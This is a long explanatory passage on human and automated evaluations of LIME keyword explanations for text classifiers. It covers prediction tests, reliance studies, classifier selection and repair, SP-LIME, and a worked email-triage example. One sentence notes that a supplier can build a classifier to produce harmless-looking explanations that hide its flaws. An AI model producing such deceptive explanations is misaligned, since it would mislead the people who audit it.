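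For *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) collected 15,300 judgements from crowd workers on film reviews and on messages from the atheism and Christianity newsgroups. The workers saw a text with 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed which label a small neural network had given it. With random highlights, they were right 52% of the time on film reviews and 62% on newsgroup messages. With LIME's keywords, based on 5,000 perturbed texts, they were right 85% of the time on film reviews and 76% on newsgroup messages.

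All the highlighted words supported the label that the workers had to guess, so this result is weaker evidence for LIME than it appears. Someone who sees "funniest" and "hilarious" highlighted will guess "positive" without learning how the network would treat another review.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) warn that even the position of the highlights could give away the label, as the position of the selected words could in Jacovi and Goldberg's two-stage classifiers. They prevent this by showing participants the explanations while they are learning but not during the test.

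In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) show that the results depend heavily on the question people are asked. They recruited 367 crowd workers for Amazon reviews and 121 graduates and postgraduate students for abstracts in computer science, mathematics and physics. The classifiers were convolutional networks, an older type that detects short runs of words. Confident answers scored 1 if correct and −1 if wrong, while unsure answers scored 0.5 or −0.5.

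In one task, participants saw only the three strongest fragments from a text and guessed its class. The score measured agreement with the classifier, even where the classifier was wrong. LIME averaged 0.69 on the reviews and 0.70 on the abstracts, the best result of the nine methods, while random words scored 0.06 and 0.07.

In another task, participants had to guess the *true* class of texts on which the classifier was unsure. They saw the predicted class, the probabilities and three fragments for and against the prediction, but not the full text. LIME scored 0.02 and −0.02, no better than random words. On the Amazon reviews, it scored 0.50 where the classifier was right and −0.45 where it was wrong, so participants seem to have mostly followed the prediction. LIME also scored close to zero when participants had to pick the better of two classifiers.

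In one Amazon review, a customer wrote that the handles of some kitchen tongs "didn't fit comfortably", and LIME listed "comfortably" as evidence for a positive label. The word may well have pushed the classifier toward that label, but seeing it alone would not help anyone work out what the customer thought.

### When participants solve the task themselves

Pruthi and colleagues used a BERT classifier that labelled film reviews correctly 93.5% of the time. A participant who ignored the explanations and judged every review correctly would predict the classifier's output 93.5% of the time. A high score on such texts is therefore very weak evidence that the participant knows anything about the classifier.

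Nguyen's study had a milder form of this problem. The network had classified 69% of the newsgroup messages in the test correctly, so a perfect reader who ignored the highlights would have scored 69%, not far below the 76% for LIME. Splitting the results by whether the network was right gives a better picture. These are the averages for ten highlighted words:

| Texts | Random words, network right | Random words, network wrong | LIME, network right | LIME, network wrong |
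|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 57% | 47% | 90% | 80% |
| Newsgroup messages | 66% | 51% | 79% | 67% |

The columns for wrong predictions are the most informative, because a reader's own judgement of the text gives the wrong answer in those cases. LIME's keywords still helped a great deal, but they may have done so just by giving away the label.

A study can remove the advantage of solving the task by using equal numbers of right and wrong predictions for each class, so that a participant who always gives the true label scores 50%. This selection makes the classifier look much worse than it is, so the study should tell participants how the texts were chosen and report results for right and wrong predictions separately.

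### Do deletion scores predict human performance?

Deletion scores only weakly predicted how well people guessed labels in Nguyen's study, which suggests that they can't replace a human study. Nguyen compared the share of workers who guessed a label correctly with the average fall in the network's probability as the top ten words were deleted one by one. On film reviews, the correlation was between 0.15 and 0.37, depending on whether the network was right and which label it gave. For one group of correctly classified newsgroup messages it was −0.16, so workers tended to do slightly worse where the deletion score was better.

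The network's confidence also affected the guesses. On film reviews, a deletion measure, the network's confidence and the type of prediction together accounted for at most 18% of the variation in workers' accuracy. This is to be expected, because deletion tests whether the words matter to the classifier, while workers have to recognise which label the words support. For example, the words that pushed one atheist's message towards Christianity included "seminary" and "thanks", and most workers could not tell which label those words supported.

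Pruthi and colleagues found a larger gap when they used neural networks in place of human students. Each student network learned to imitate the film-review classifier, with or without highlighted words in its training examples. LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores of the seven methods they compared. But in one test with 1,000 training examples, the student agreed with the classifier 91.3% of the time with LIME's words, 91.5% without any highlighted words, and 93.9% with attention weights.

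LIME did help some of the other student networks slightly. It also had very few queries, only twice as many perturbed texts as the review had tokens. Pruthi and colleagues attribute LIME's good deletion scores to circularity, because the deletion test uses texts like those LIME was fitted on.

### Predicting outputs on new texts

Hase and Bansal (2020) designed the study in *Evaluating Explainable AI* to avoid both problems. They tested people on different texts from the ones explained, compared results for the same examples with and without explanations, balanced right and wrong predictions, and required an answer for every text. The last requirement matters for methods like Anchors, whose rules apply only to some inputs. If participants could skip the other inputs, a method with very narrow rules might look excellent.

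In the study, 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 responses in 39 tests. The text classifier was an LSTM that labelled sentences from film reviews with 81% accuracy. For comparison, another network used tables of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the *forward* test, participants studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new ones. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the *counterfactual* test, they saw an input and its output, then predicted the output for an altered version of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original and then with one.

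With the two tests combined, LIME raised accuracy on the tables by 11.25 percentage points (*p* = 0.014). On text, the gain was only 0.99 points (*p* = 0.834), from an average starting accuracy of about 63%. None of the other four methods made a significant difference to the combined results on either kind of data.

A keyword list can help people predict the label of an altered sentence when the alteration keeps the keywords. In one example, a review began "Pretty much sucks" but also mentioned "a funny moment or two", and the classifier called it positive. LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment". The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept both keywords, and the label stayed the same. People predicted this correctly in three of six answers before seeing the explanations and in five of six afterward, though these counts pool LIME with another method.

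The other sentence praised "a bittersweet film" that was "rich with human events". Changing three words made the label negative. All three were in LIME's list, but their weights were below 0.04, while the surrogate's intercept was 0.91. Nobody could have predicted the change from those numbers, so the failure was in the explanation rather than in how people read it.

The forward test also requires participants to apply the weights from one text to another, which LIME was not designed for. A poor result shows that participants did not gain general knowledge of the classifier from a few local explanations, but the weights may still be correct for their own texts. Some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned because they could not look back at the examples.

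Pruthi and colleagues ran a similar test with 30 crowd workers. Each worker saw 40 film reviews with highlighted words and the classifier's outputs, then guessed the outputs for 20 more reviews without highlights. The classifier had got half of the reviews wrong. The workers' average accuracy was 68% after seeing LIME's highlights, 69% after attention weights and 75% after random highlights.

None of these differences was statistically significant (*p* = 0.35 for random highlights against LIME, 0.14 for random highlights against attention, and 0.87 for LIME against attention). Results from only 30 people in three groups are not enough to conclude that random highlights are better. The study also had no group without highlights, so it can't show whether highlighting LIME's words helped or hurt.

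### Letting people edit the text

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gave participants much more freedom to explore. Its 173 crowd workers guessed how a classifier had labelled hotel reviews from the same collection of genuine and fake reviews used in the "Chicago" study. People identify the fakes only about 60% of the time, so judging for themselves which reviews were fake would not have helped the workers much.

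After each guess, participants had three minutes to edit the review and lower the classifier's confidence in its label. They saw the new output after every change. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", but could not change what the review said about the stay. Each participant saw 20 training reviews, which came with explanations in most groups, and 10 test reviews without explanations. A test review followed every two training reviews, which put less strain on memory.

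The results for BERT were as follows. The first column covers all the reviews, because participants never saw an explanation before guessing.

| Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Labels changed in training | Labels changed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from a linear imitation of BERT | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
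| The same weights plus a list of cue words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved the guesses. LIME did not help with editing either, even while its highlights were on the screen. Integrated gradients helped only during training.

Arora and colleagues took the cue words from a linear classifier, which they trained to imitate BERT's labels on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. They showed participants its 20 strongest words for each class. These words are a global explanation because they describe the classifier's behaviour across many texts. Participants who saw them changed the label of 31.6% of the test reviews, compared with 12.4% in the group without explanations, a statistically significant difference.

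Participants paid attention to LIME's highlights. The first word they replaced was among the top fifth of highlighted words 67% of the time, compared with about 20% expected by chance. But editing LIME's words reduced BERT's confidence less than editing words from integrated gradients or the linear imitation of BERT. LIME may have picked words that mattered less to BERT, or participants may have replaced them with words that had a similar effect. Running the deletion tests on the same lists of words would have helped distinguish these explanations.

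The study also shows that guessing labels and editing reviews measure different abilities. The group with the cue words was the best at changing labels but slightly worse at guessing them than the group without explanations. Guessing a label requires weighing the whole review, whereas knowing a few influential words may be enough to change the label.

### What ratings measure

Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed "why the system thought what it did". LIME received the highest average rating for both text (4.78) and tables (5.36). On text, however, there was almost no measured gain in participants' accuracy with LIME.

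Another method in the study explained each prediction with a similar example from the training data. It had the lowest average rating on the tables, so a team that chose its method by ratings would probably have rejected it. But it was the only method with a significant gain in the counterfactual test, 9.5 points across tables and text.

Hase and Bansal also checked whether participants answered more accurately after explanations they rated highly, and found no evidence that ratings predicted correct answers. For text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval), so a weak relationship is still possible.

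Participants' confidence is not much better as a measure. In Nguyen's study, LIME raised accuracy on film reviews from 52% to 85%, but average confidence rose only from 3.4 to 3.7 on a five-point scale.

*Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024) compared local and global explanations in a study with both experts and non-experts. Participants found global explanations more satisfying and trustworthy than local ones, but the global explanations were less practical. Arora and colleagues' participants, however, got the most practical use out of global cue words. Both findings can be right, because how practical an explanation is depends on the task. Someone dealing with a single decision needs different information from someone learning to manipulate a classifier.

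Ratings can't replace a test of what people can do with a keyword list, but they are still worth collecting. They can show that the list is tiring to read or that people would refuse to use it, which an accuracy score would not.

### Are single words too little?

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni compared single words with phrases of two to four words. One method they tested, layer-wise relevance propagation, traces the network's output back to its input. When people guessed the class of an abstract from this method's explanations, phrases scored 0.44 and single words 0.26. Random phrases also scored higher than random words (0.29 against 0.07), so part of the advantage of phrases is that they show more of the text. LIME's single words scored 0.70, so well-chosen words can be enough for this task.

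In the question-answering test that Hong and Roth published in June 2026, whole sentences helped the predictor far more than single words did. The predictor already had the full passage, so the sentences gave it no new text and could help only by showing which part of the passage had influenced the first answer.

However, the predictor was a language model, GPT-5-mini, and the scores for words and sentences came from a method other than LIME. The predictor also responded to explanations in ways that people may not. The gain fell from 10–17 percentage points to 8–9 when the explanation named the most important words as well as the sentence, even though this gave the predictor more information.

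In the same study, the most helpful explanations were the models' own step-by-step reasoning, which added 18 to 24 points. But one model's reasoning also helped predict other models' answers. Llama 3's reasoning added 24 points to predictions of its own answers and an average of 18 points to predictions of the other models' answers. Much of the help must therefore have come from information about the passage and the question that any competent model would use to solve the task.

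None of this settles whether sentences or keywords work better for people who use a text classifier.

### What a result of "no effect" means

These studies have too little data to show that LIME helps people with tables but not with text. In Hase and Bansal's study, the 95% confidence interval for LIME's effect on text runs from about −9 to +11 points, which is compatible with both a considerable loss and a gain as large as most teams would hope for.

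The interval for tables runs from about 2 to 20 points and overlaps the one for text. If the two estimates are independent, they differ by about 10 points, give or take 13, so the study did not establish that LIME works better on tables than on text. The gain on tables was the only significant result among ten combinations of method and data. Even if none of the methods worked, ten independent tests would produce at least one *p*-value of 0.014 or lower about 13% of the time. Hase and Bansal advise caution because the intervals are wide.

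Arora and colleagues' result is more informative. They estimated LIME's effect on guesses as zero, with an interval from −5.5 to +5.4 points. A gain of 10 points looks unlikely for that classifier and those reviews, but a gain of 4 points is possible. For labels changed in the test, the interval runs from −12.5 to +3.7 points, so a large benefit is unlikely there too.

To show that an explanation has no useful effect, researchers have to decide before the study what the smallest useful gain would be. If that is 5 points, the whole confidence interval for the gain must lie below 5. A *p*-value above 0.05 isn't enough, because a very small study will usually produce one even if the explanation works.

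### A minimal study

A team that wants to know whether LIME's keywords help people predict its classifier's output should run the faithfulness tests first. If the keywords don't reflect the classifier and people predict poorly, the team still won't know whether people could use a more faithful list.

The study needs three groups, all of which see the same texts and the classifier's labels. One group sees no highlights, another sees random words highlighted, and the last sees the same number of LIME keywords highlighted. Comparing the last two groups shows whether any benefit comes from the choice of words or merely from highlighting. A few easy questions at the start can identify people who think they should give the correct label instead of the classifier's.

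Each person alternates between practice texts and test texts, 20 of each. For a practice text, they guess the label and then see the classifier's answer, with highlights if their group has them. The test texts never have highlights. With two classes, each set of 20 should contain five texts for every combination of true and predicted label, and participants should know that half of the predictions are wrong. It is best to prepare several sets so that the result doesn't depend on 20 unusual texts.

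Ten edited texts at the end would test whether participants can predict if an edit changes the label, which is the task keywords are best suited to. Participants see a text and its label, with keywords highlighted if their group gets highlights, and then a version with one or two words changed. They say whether the label changed, which it should have in half of the cases. Some edits should change words outside the keyword list, and the edited sentences should still read naturally.

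The smaller the gain a team wants to detect, the more participants it needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%, a comparison of two groups needs about 350 independent guesses in each. But one person's guesses tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.05 and each person sees 20 test texts, each group needs around 690 guesses, or 35 people. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would then take more than 140 people per group. The team can run a short pilot to check whether the assumed correlation is realistic.

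The main result is the difference in test accuracy between the LIME group and each of the other groups, with a confidence interval that accounts for variation between people and between texts. The team should report right and wrong predictions separately, and analyse the edits on their own. One rating question at the end would show whether the people who liked the keywords were also the ones who could use them.

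If the team decided in advance that a gain of 5 points would be worthwhile, an interval from 6 to 14 would justify showing the keywords for this purpose, and one from −4 to 3 would justify looking for a different explanation. With an interval from −3 to 12, the team would need more participants to decide.

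## Deciding how far to trust the classifier

People use keyword lists to decide whether to accept a single prediction, which classifier to use, and how to repair a faulty one. A list that raises people's trust helps with these decisions only if the classifier deserves the extra trust.

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, describe trust in a model as trust that a contract, written or unwritten, will hold. For a spam filter, the contract might be that it almost never hides a real message. They distinguish warranted trust, which the model's trustworthiness supports, from unwarranted trust, which might come only from an attractive display.

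For single predictions, researchers usually measure *reliance*, which is whether a person follows the classifier's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from wrong advice and act accordingly. Following every suggestion of an accurate system is not appropriate reliance, even if the results are good.

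Keywords can raise a reviewer's accuracy while also leading the reviewer to accept more of the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a classifier with two classes labels 80 out of 100 texts correctly. Without keywords, a reviewer accepts 70 of the 80 correct labels and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. With only two classes, rejecting a wrong label gives the right one, so the reviewer gets 70 + 10 = 80 texts right. With keywords, the reviewer accepts 76 of the correct labels and 15 of the wrong ones, and gets 76 + 5 = 81 texts right. The reviewer's accuracy rises by one percentage point, but the share of the classifier's mistakes that the reviewer accepts rises from 50% to 75%.

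In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI system gave participants advice that was right 75% of the time. Adding explanations and more detailed advice raised the study's measure of appropriate reliance from 61.8% to 66.9%. The score rose because participants followed the system more often and most of its advice was right, not because they got better at telling good advice from bad.

### Accepting one prediction

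Ribeiro and colleagues first tested this use of LIME with a simulated reader instead of people. They trained four kinds of classifier on book and DVD reviews and declared a random 25% of the features untrustworthy, like "Posting". A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing those features from the review changed the classifier's label. The simulated reader received ten keywords, removed the untrustworthy ones from LIME's surrogate, and rejected the prediction if the surrogate's label changed.

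The simulated reader made better decisions with LIME than with any of three other methods, for every classifier and both collections. Part of this lead came from the rules of the test. Two of the other methods gave no weights, so the reader rejected a prediction if its list contained even one untrustworthy word. When a quarter of all words are untrustworthy, a list of ten random words has only a 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 6% chance of containing none of them, so a reader given random lists would reject nearly every prediction. The simulated reader also recognised every untrustworthy word, which real readers cannot do.

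#### When the classifier is better than the person

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked crowd workers to spot fake reviews of Chicago hotels, and 80 people saw each version of the display. The classifier, an older type called a linear support vector machine, was right 87% of the time. The highlights marked the ten words with the largest coefficients and did not come from LIME.

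Without help, people were right 51.1% of the time. The classifier's label raised this to 61.9%, and the label with highlights raised it to 72.5%. The gain from adding highlights is weak evidence that they work, because anything that made people follow the classifier more often in this task would have raised their accuracy. They would have been right more than 72.5% of the time if they had always followed it.

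With the highlights, people followed the classifier on 78.7% of the reviews. Combined with their accuracy, this implies that they followed it about 79% of the time when it was right and 74% when it was wrong, so they barely distinguished its correct labels from its wrong ones. Highlighting random words also made people follow the classifier more often, on 73.4% of the reviews. The choice of words therefore had some effect, but much of the extra trust came from seeing any highlights at all.

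A false statement about accuracy had a similar effect. People did better when the display gave the classifier's accuracy as only 50% than when it gave no figure, presumably because they followed the label more often. This effect largely disappeared when the display added that 50% meant being right 5 times out of 10.

#### When the classifier and the person are equally good

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues, including Ribeiro, chose texts on which the classifier was about as accurate as an unassisted person. The person and the classifier could then correct some of each other's mistakes, so simply following the classifier would not give the best result. The classifier was RoBERTa, LIME produced the explanations for beer and book reviews, and around 100 participants used each version of the display.

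On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the classifier 84%. People who saw the classifier's label and its confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. Adding LIME's highlights for the predicted label gave 88%, not a significant difference. The highlights made people more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

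Book reviews were an exception, where participants' accuracy on the classifier's mistakes was 5% higher with highlights than with confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those mistakes were easy to see, so participants may have learned to rely on the classifier less.

They also tried highlighting words for both labels whenever the classifier was unsure. People then agreed less often with the uncertain predictions, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Accuracy also did not improve significantly when a researcher chose the highlighted phrases by hand, so better keywords might not have solved the problem.

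Sensible keywords might mislead even experts. Löfström, Löfström and Johansson (2018), in *Interpretable Instance-Based Text Classification for Social Science Research Projects*, showed six Swedish media experts news articles with keywords found by removing one word at a time. The classifier had confidently mislabelled two of the articles. In seven of the twelve answers about these two, the expert judged the wrong label correct, often pointing to keywords that seemed to support it. The study is tiny, the articles were hard to classify, and there was no group without keywords, so it can only illustrate how this might happen.

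#### Studies with language models

Newer studies mostly use written explanations, but Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, also tested highlights. GPT-4 labelled tutors' praise of students as effective or not and highlighted the passages it gave as evidence. The 95 participants included 47 trained tutors, and GPT-4's advice was right 80% of the time. The highlights had no significant effect on participants' accuracy or over-reliance, but they raised the time per judgement from about six to twelve seconds. Written explanations increased over-reliance without significantly improving accuracy.

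Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, a study of 320 people using GPT-4o's predictions about students' grades and adults' incomes. Written explanations made people more likely to follow both correct and incorrect predictions, and did not change people's accuracy.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report a counterexample in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave people law-school admission questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, chosen so that 60% were right. People who saw only the answers were right 48.5% of the time, and those who also saw the model's reasoning were right 72.5% of the time. The second group accepted more of the right answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and corrected more of the wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%), which is what we would expect if their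 trust was better placed. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had only 20 people.

On visual puzzles, however, Cohen and colleagues found that explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. The results probably differ because a reader can check a written argument about a logic question step by step. A keyword list contains no argument to check, only pointers to parts of the text that the reader still has to interpret. In a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* likewise found that participants considered the underlying evidence more useful than the explanations, whether or not the AI's advice was correct.

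A well-calibrated confidence score is the better default for deciding whether to accept a single prediction. If a classifier is well calibrated, its predictions with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Neural networks often need an adjustment to achieve this, as RoBERTa did in Bansal and colleagues' study. If the display includes keywords, it should also show the full text and the words that count against the label.

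A program can also use the weights to choose which predictions a person should check. *X-MAP* (2026) compares the pattern of SHAP weights in a possible spam or phishing message with the patterns in messages that the classifier labelled correctly. A large difference suggests that the classifier made a mistake. The comparison doesn't require a reader to judge whether the words look reasonable.

### Choosing between classifiers

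In their best-known human study, Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to choose between two newsgroup classifiers. One was the support vector machine that relied on "Posting" and similar words. The other was another support vector machine, trained after the researchers removed many of the words that would not help on other data.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
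|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Someone who went by test accuracy would have chosen the wrong classifier. The participants were crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning. They saw six messages with six keywords from each classifier, side by side, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. The keywords came from either LIME or the greedy method used in the recovery test, which removes words until the label changes. The messages were chosen either at random or by a method called SP-LIME. Each of the four combinations had 100 participants.

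Participants were good at finding the better classifier in all four groups. LIME's keywords worked better than the greedy method's, and selected messages worked much better than random ones.

#### How SP-LIME selects texts

SP stands for "submodular pick". The method looks for a few texts whose keywords together cover the words that matter across the whole collection. LIME first explains every text. *W*<sub>ij</sub> is the absolute weight of word *j* in the explanation of text *i*, or 0 if the word isn't in the list. The importance of a word is

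*I*<sub>j</sub> = √( Σ<sub>i</sub> *W*<sub>ij</sub> )

The square root keeps very common keywords from dominating. The coverage of a set of texts *V* is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of their explanations:

*c*(*V*) = Σ<sub>j</sub> *I*<sub>j</sub> × [1 if *W*<sub>ij</sub> > 0 for some text *i* in *V*, otherwise 0]

SP-LIME tries to find the set with the highest coverage among those with at most *B* texts, where *B* is the number the reader has time for. Here is a small example with four messages and *B* = 2:

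| Message | Posting | Host | God | church | Coverage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Importance | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

The weights of "Posting" add up to 0.36, so its importance is 0.6. SP-LIME picks message 1 first because it covers the most. Message 2 would then add nothing, since the reader has already seen "Posting". Message 3 would add 0.7 and message 4 would add 0.4, so SP-LIME picks message 3 second. Choosing the two messages with the largest total weights would have given messages 1 and 2, and the reader would have seen only header words.

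Finding the best set takes too long for a large collection, so SP-LIME adds one text at a time in this way. This method always reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the highest possible coverage.

The method takes a lot of computation because LIME has to explain every text before the selection starts. For 1,000 texts at the default sample size, LIME queries the classifier five million times. The method can also miss a rare fault, because a word that appears in few explanations usually has low importance. A word also counts as covered even if its weight is tiny, so words whose weights are mostly noise can influence the selection.

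Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a simulation with pairs of random forests. They added ten artificial words to the data. In the training and validation data, each word was twice as common in one class as in the other, but in the test data it was equally common in both. The forests in each pair differed by at most 0.1 percentage points in validation accuracy but by at least 5 in test accuracy. A simulated reader distrusted any artificial word that appeared in the explanations and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on such words. Over 800 runs, the reader made the best choices with LIME explanations of selected texts, especially when it saw only a few explanations.

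#### How far the result carries over

The human study compared explanation methods with each other but had no group without explanations. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) points out that people might have done as well without any. That seems unlikely when the task is to choose the better classifier, since the messages alone give little evidence of which one it is. But a single list of each classifier's strongest words might have worked as well as LIME.

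A more serious limit is that people could easily recognise the flaw, even without knowing any machine learning. When Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni asked people to pick the better of two neural networks, LIME scored close to zero. Their weaker networks had no such obvious fault. One had too little training on product reviews, and the other had learned to recognise computer science, mathematics and physics from abstracts on one narrow topic in each field. The two networks being compared gave the same label as each other on every text that participants saw, so the keywords were the main clue to which was better.

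Ribeiro and colleagues also built a deliberately flawed image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The loss of trust was justified, but the students never judged a sound classifier, so the study can't show whether explanations would have made them distrust one of those too.

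In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted spurious signals and tested models that relied on them. The explanations were ineffective for detecting a signal when the user did not already know what to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some explanations also pointed to a spurious signal in models that did not use it. In text, the closest equivalent of a blurred background might be a message's length or punctuation, which a list of words would show badly or not at all.

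*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports more encouraging results for some methods. It compares the explanations of a model that relies on a spurious signal with those of a model that doesn't. A team could borrow this idea by training a second classifier on texts from another source and looking for keywords that only the first one uses.

Someone can also design a classifier to produce harmless-looking explanations, so a sensible keyword list is especially weak reassurance when the supplier has a reason to hide something.

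### Repairing a classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues then asked whether people without training in machine learning could repair the flawed newsgroup classifier. Each participant saw ten messages with ten keywords each and marked the words the classifier should not use. A program removed those words and retrained the classifier.

The first ten participants each produced a new classifier. Five new people then worked on each of these, producing 50 classifiers, and five more worked on each of the 50, producing 250. Accuracy on the web pages rose over the three rounds, although the participants did not know about this test. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of work over the three rounds.

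Participants removed an average of 200 words when SP-LIME picked the messages and 157 when the messages were picked at random, and the SP-LIME messages led to better classifiers. Participants largely agreed on which words to remove. Of the 200 words, at least half of the participants chose 174, and all of them chose 68.

This is good evidence that keyword lists can guide a repair but, as in the choice study, the bad words were easy to recognise and no group worked without explanations. Someone who had looked at a few raw messages might have deleted all the headers at once, although the names of frequent posters would have remained.

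Deleting words from the training texts suits a classifier that counts single words, because it removes everything the classifier learned about them. But the same procedure would also remove "problems" from the review classifiers, where the word reflects a real pattern. With a neural network, deleting a word leaves incomplete sentences in the training texts, and related words may still carry the same spurious signal.

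*FIND* (2020) offers another way to repair a neural network. People look at word clouds that show what individual hidden features respond to, then disable the features that are irrelevant to the task. In experiments with convolutional networks, this improved the classifiers. Unlike LIME, the method needs access to the network's internals.

Fixing a language model may have to start with its training data. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), SHAP weights for misclassified emails indicated that a version of Google's Gemma model had learned a simple, brittle rule for detecting phishing. In one case, it failed to flag a professional-looking spam newsletter. A developer could add training emails that break the rule, such as spam in the style of a newsletter, and then test the new model on emails not used in the diagnosis.

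### A worked decision

Suppose a housing association uses a classifier to mark tenants' emails as urgent or routine. The classifier gives one email a probability of 0.85 of being urgent. The association has 200 older emails with a similar probability and known labels, and the classifier was right on 170 of them. A member of staff who does not know the correct labels reads the keyword lists for all 200 and marks each list as plausible or implausible. The (invented) results are:

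| Keyword list | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 153 | 24 | 86% |
| Implausible | 17 | 6 | 74% |
| All emails | 170 | 30 | 85% |

If the keywords for the new email are "leak", "ceiling" and "tonight", the list is plausible. That raises the chance that the label is right only from 85% to 86%, so it should hardly change how far you trust the label. Most wrong predictions also had plausible lists, because a routine email can mention a leak that a plumber has already fixed.

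Plausible keyword lists are not enough reason to use the classifier either. If a fault affects 5% of emails and the association reads the lists for 20 randomly chosen emails, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of the 20 will show the fault. The association still needs accuracy figures for the kind of messages it will receive.

Now suppose the keywords are "Sent" and "iPhone". The chance that the label is right falls to 74%, a rough figure based on only 23 emails. Someone should read this email before acting on the label. The association also has a reason to investigate the classifier. If deleting the two words lowers the probability far more than deleting random words does, the classifier is probably relying on the signature "Sent from my iPhone".

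This may be a real pattern, since people with water coming through the ceiling may well write from their phones. But if tenants will soon report repairs through a web form, the signatures will disappear, and the association should test the classifier on a few hundred labelled messages from a trial of the form. If accuracy has dropped, it can remove the signatures from the training emails, retrain the classifier, and compare the old and new versions on form messages it has not used before. The keywords helped to find the possible problem, but the association should use this comparison to choose between the versions.

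In the last case, the list fails the faithfulness test. Deleting the keywords lowers the probability by 0.02, the same as deleting an equal number of random words. The list therefore gives no reason to trust this label more or less than the others, and the estimate goes back to 85%, even if the keywords were "leak" and "ceiling". Staff should not see the list, because it could still persuade them. Nobody should delete words from the training emails because of it, or prefer another classifier because its list looks better. The association can try again with more perturbed texts, another neighbourhood width or whole phrases. If every list fails, the association can still use the classifier where its measured accuracy is good enough, but not for decisions that must be explained to a tenant.
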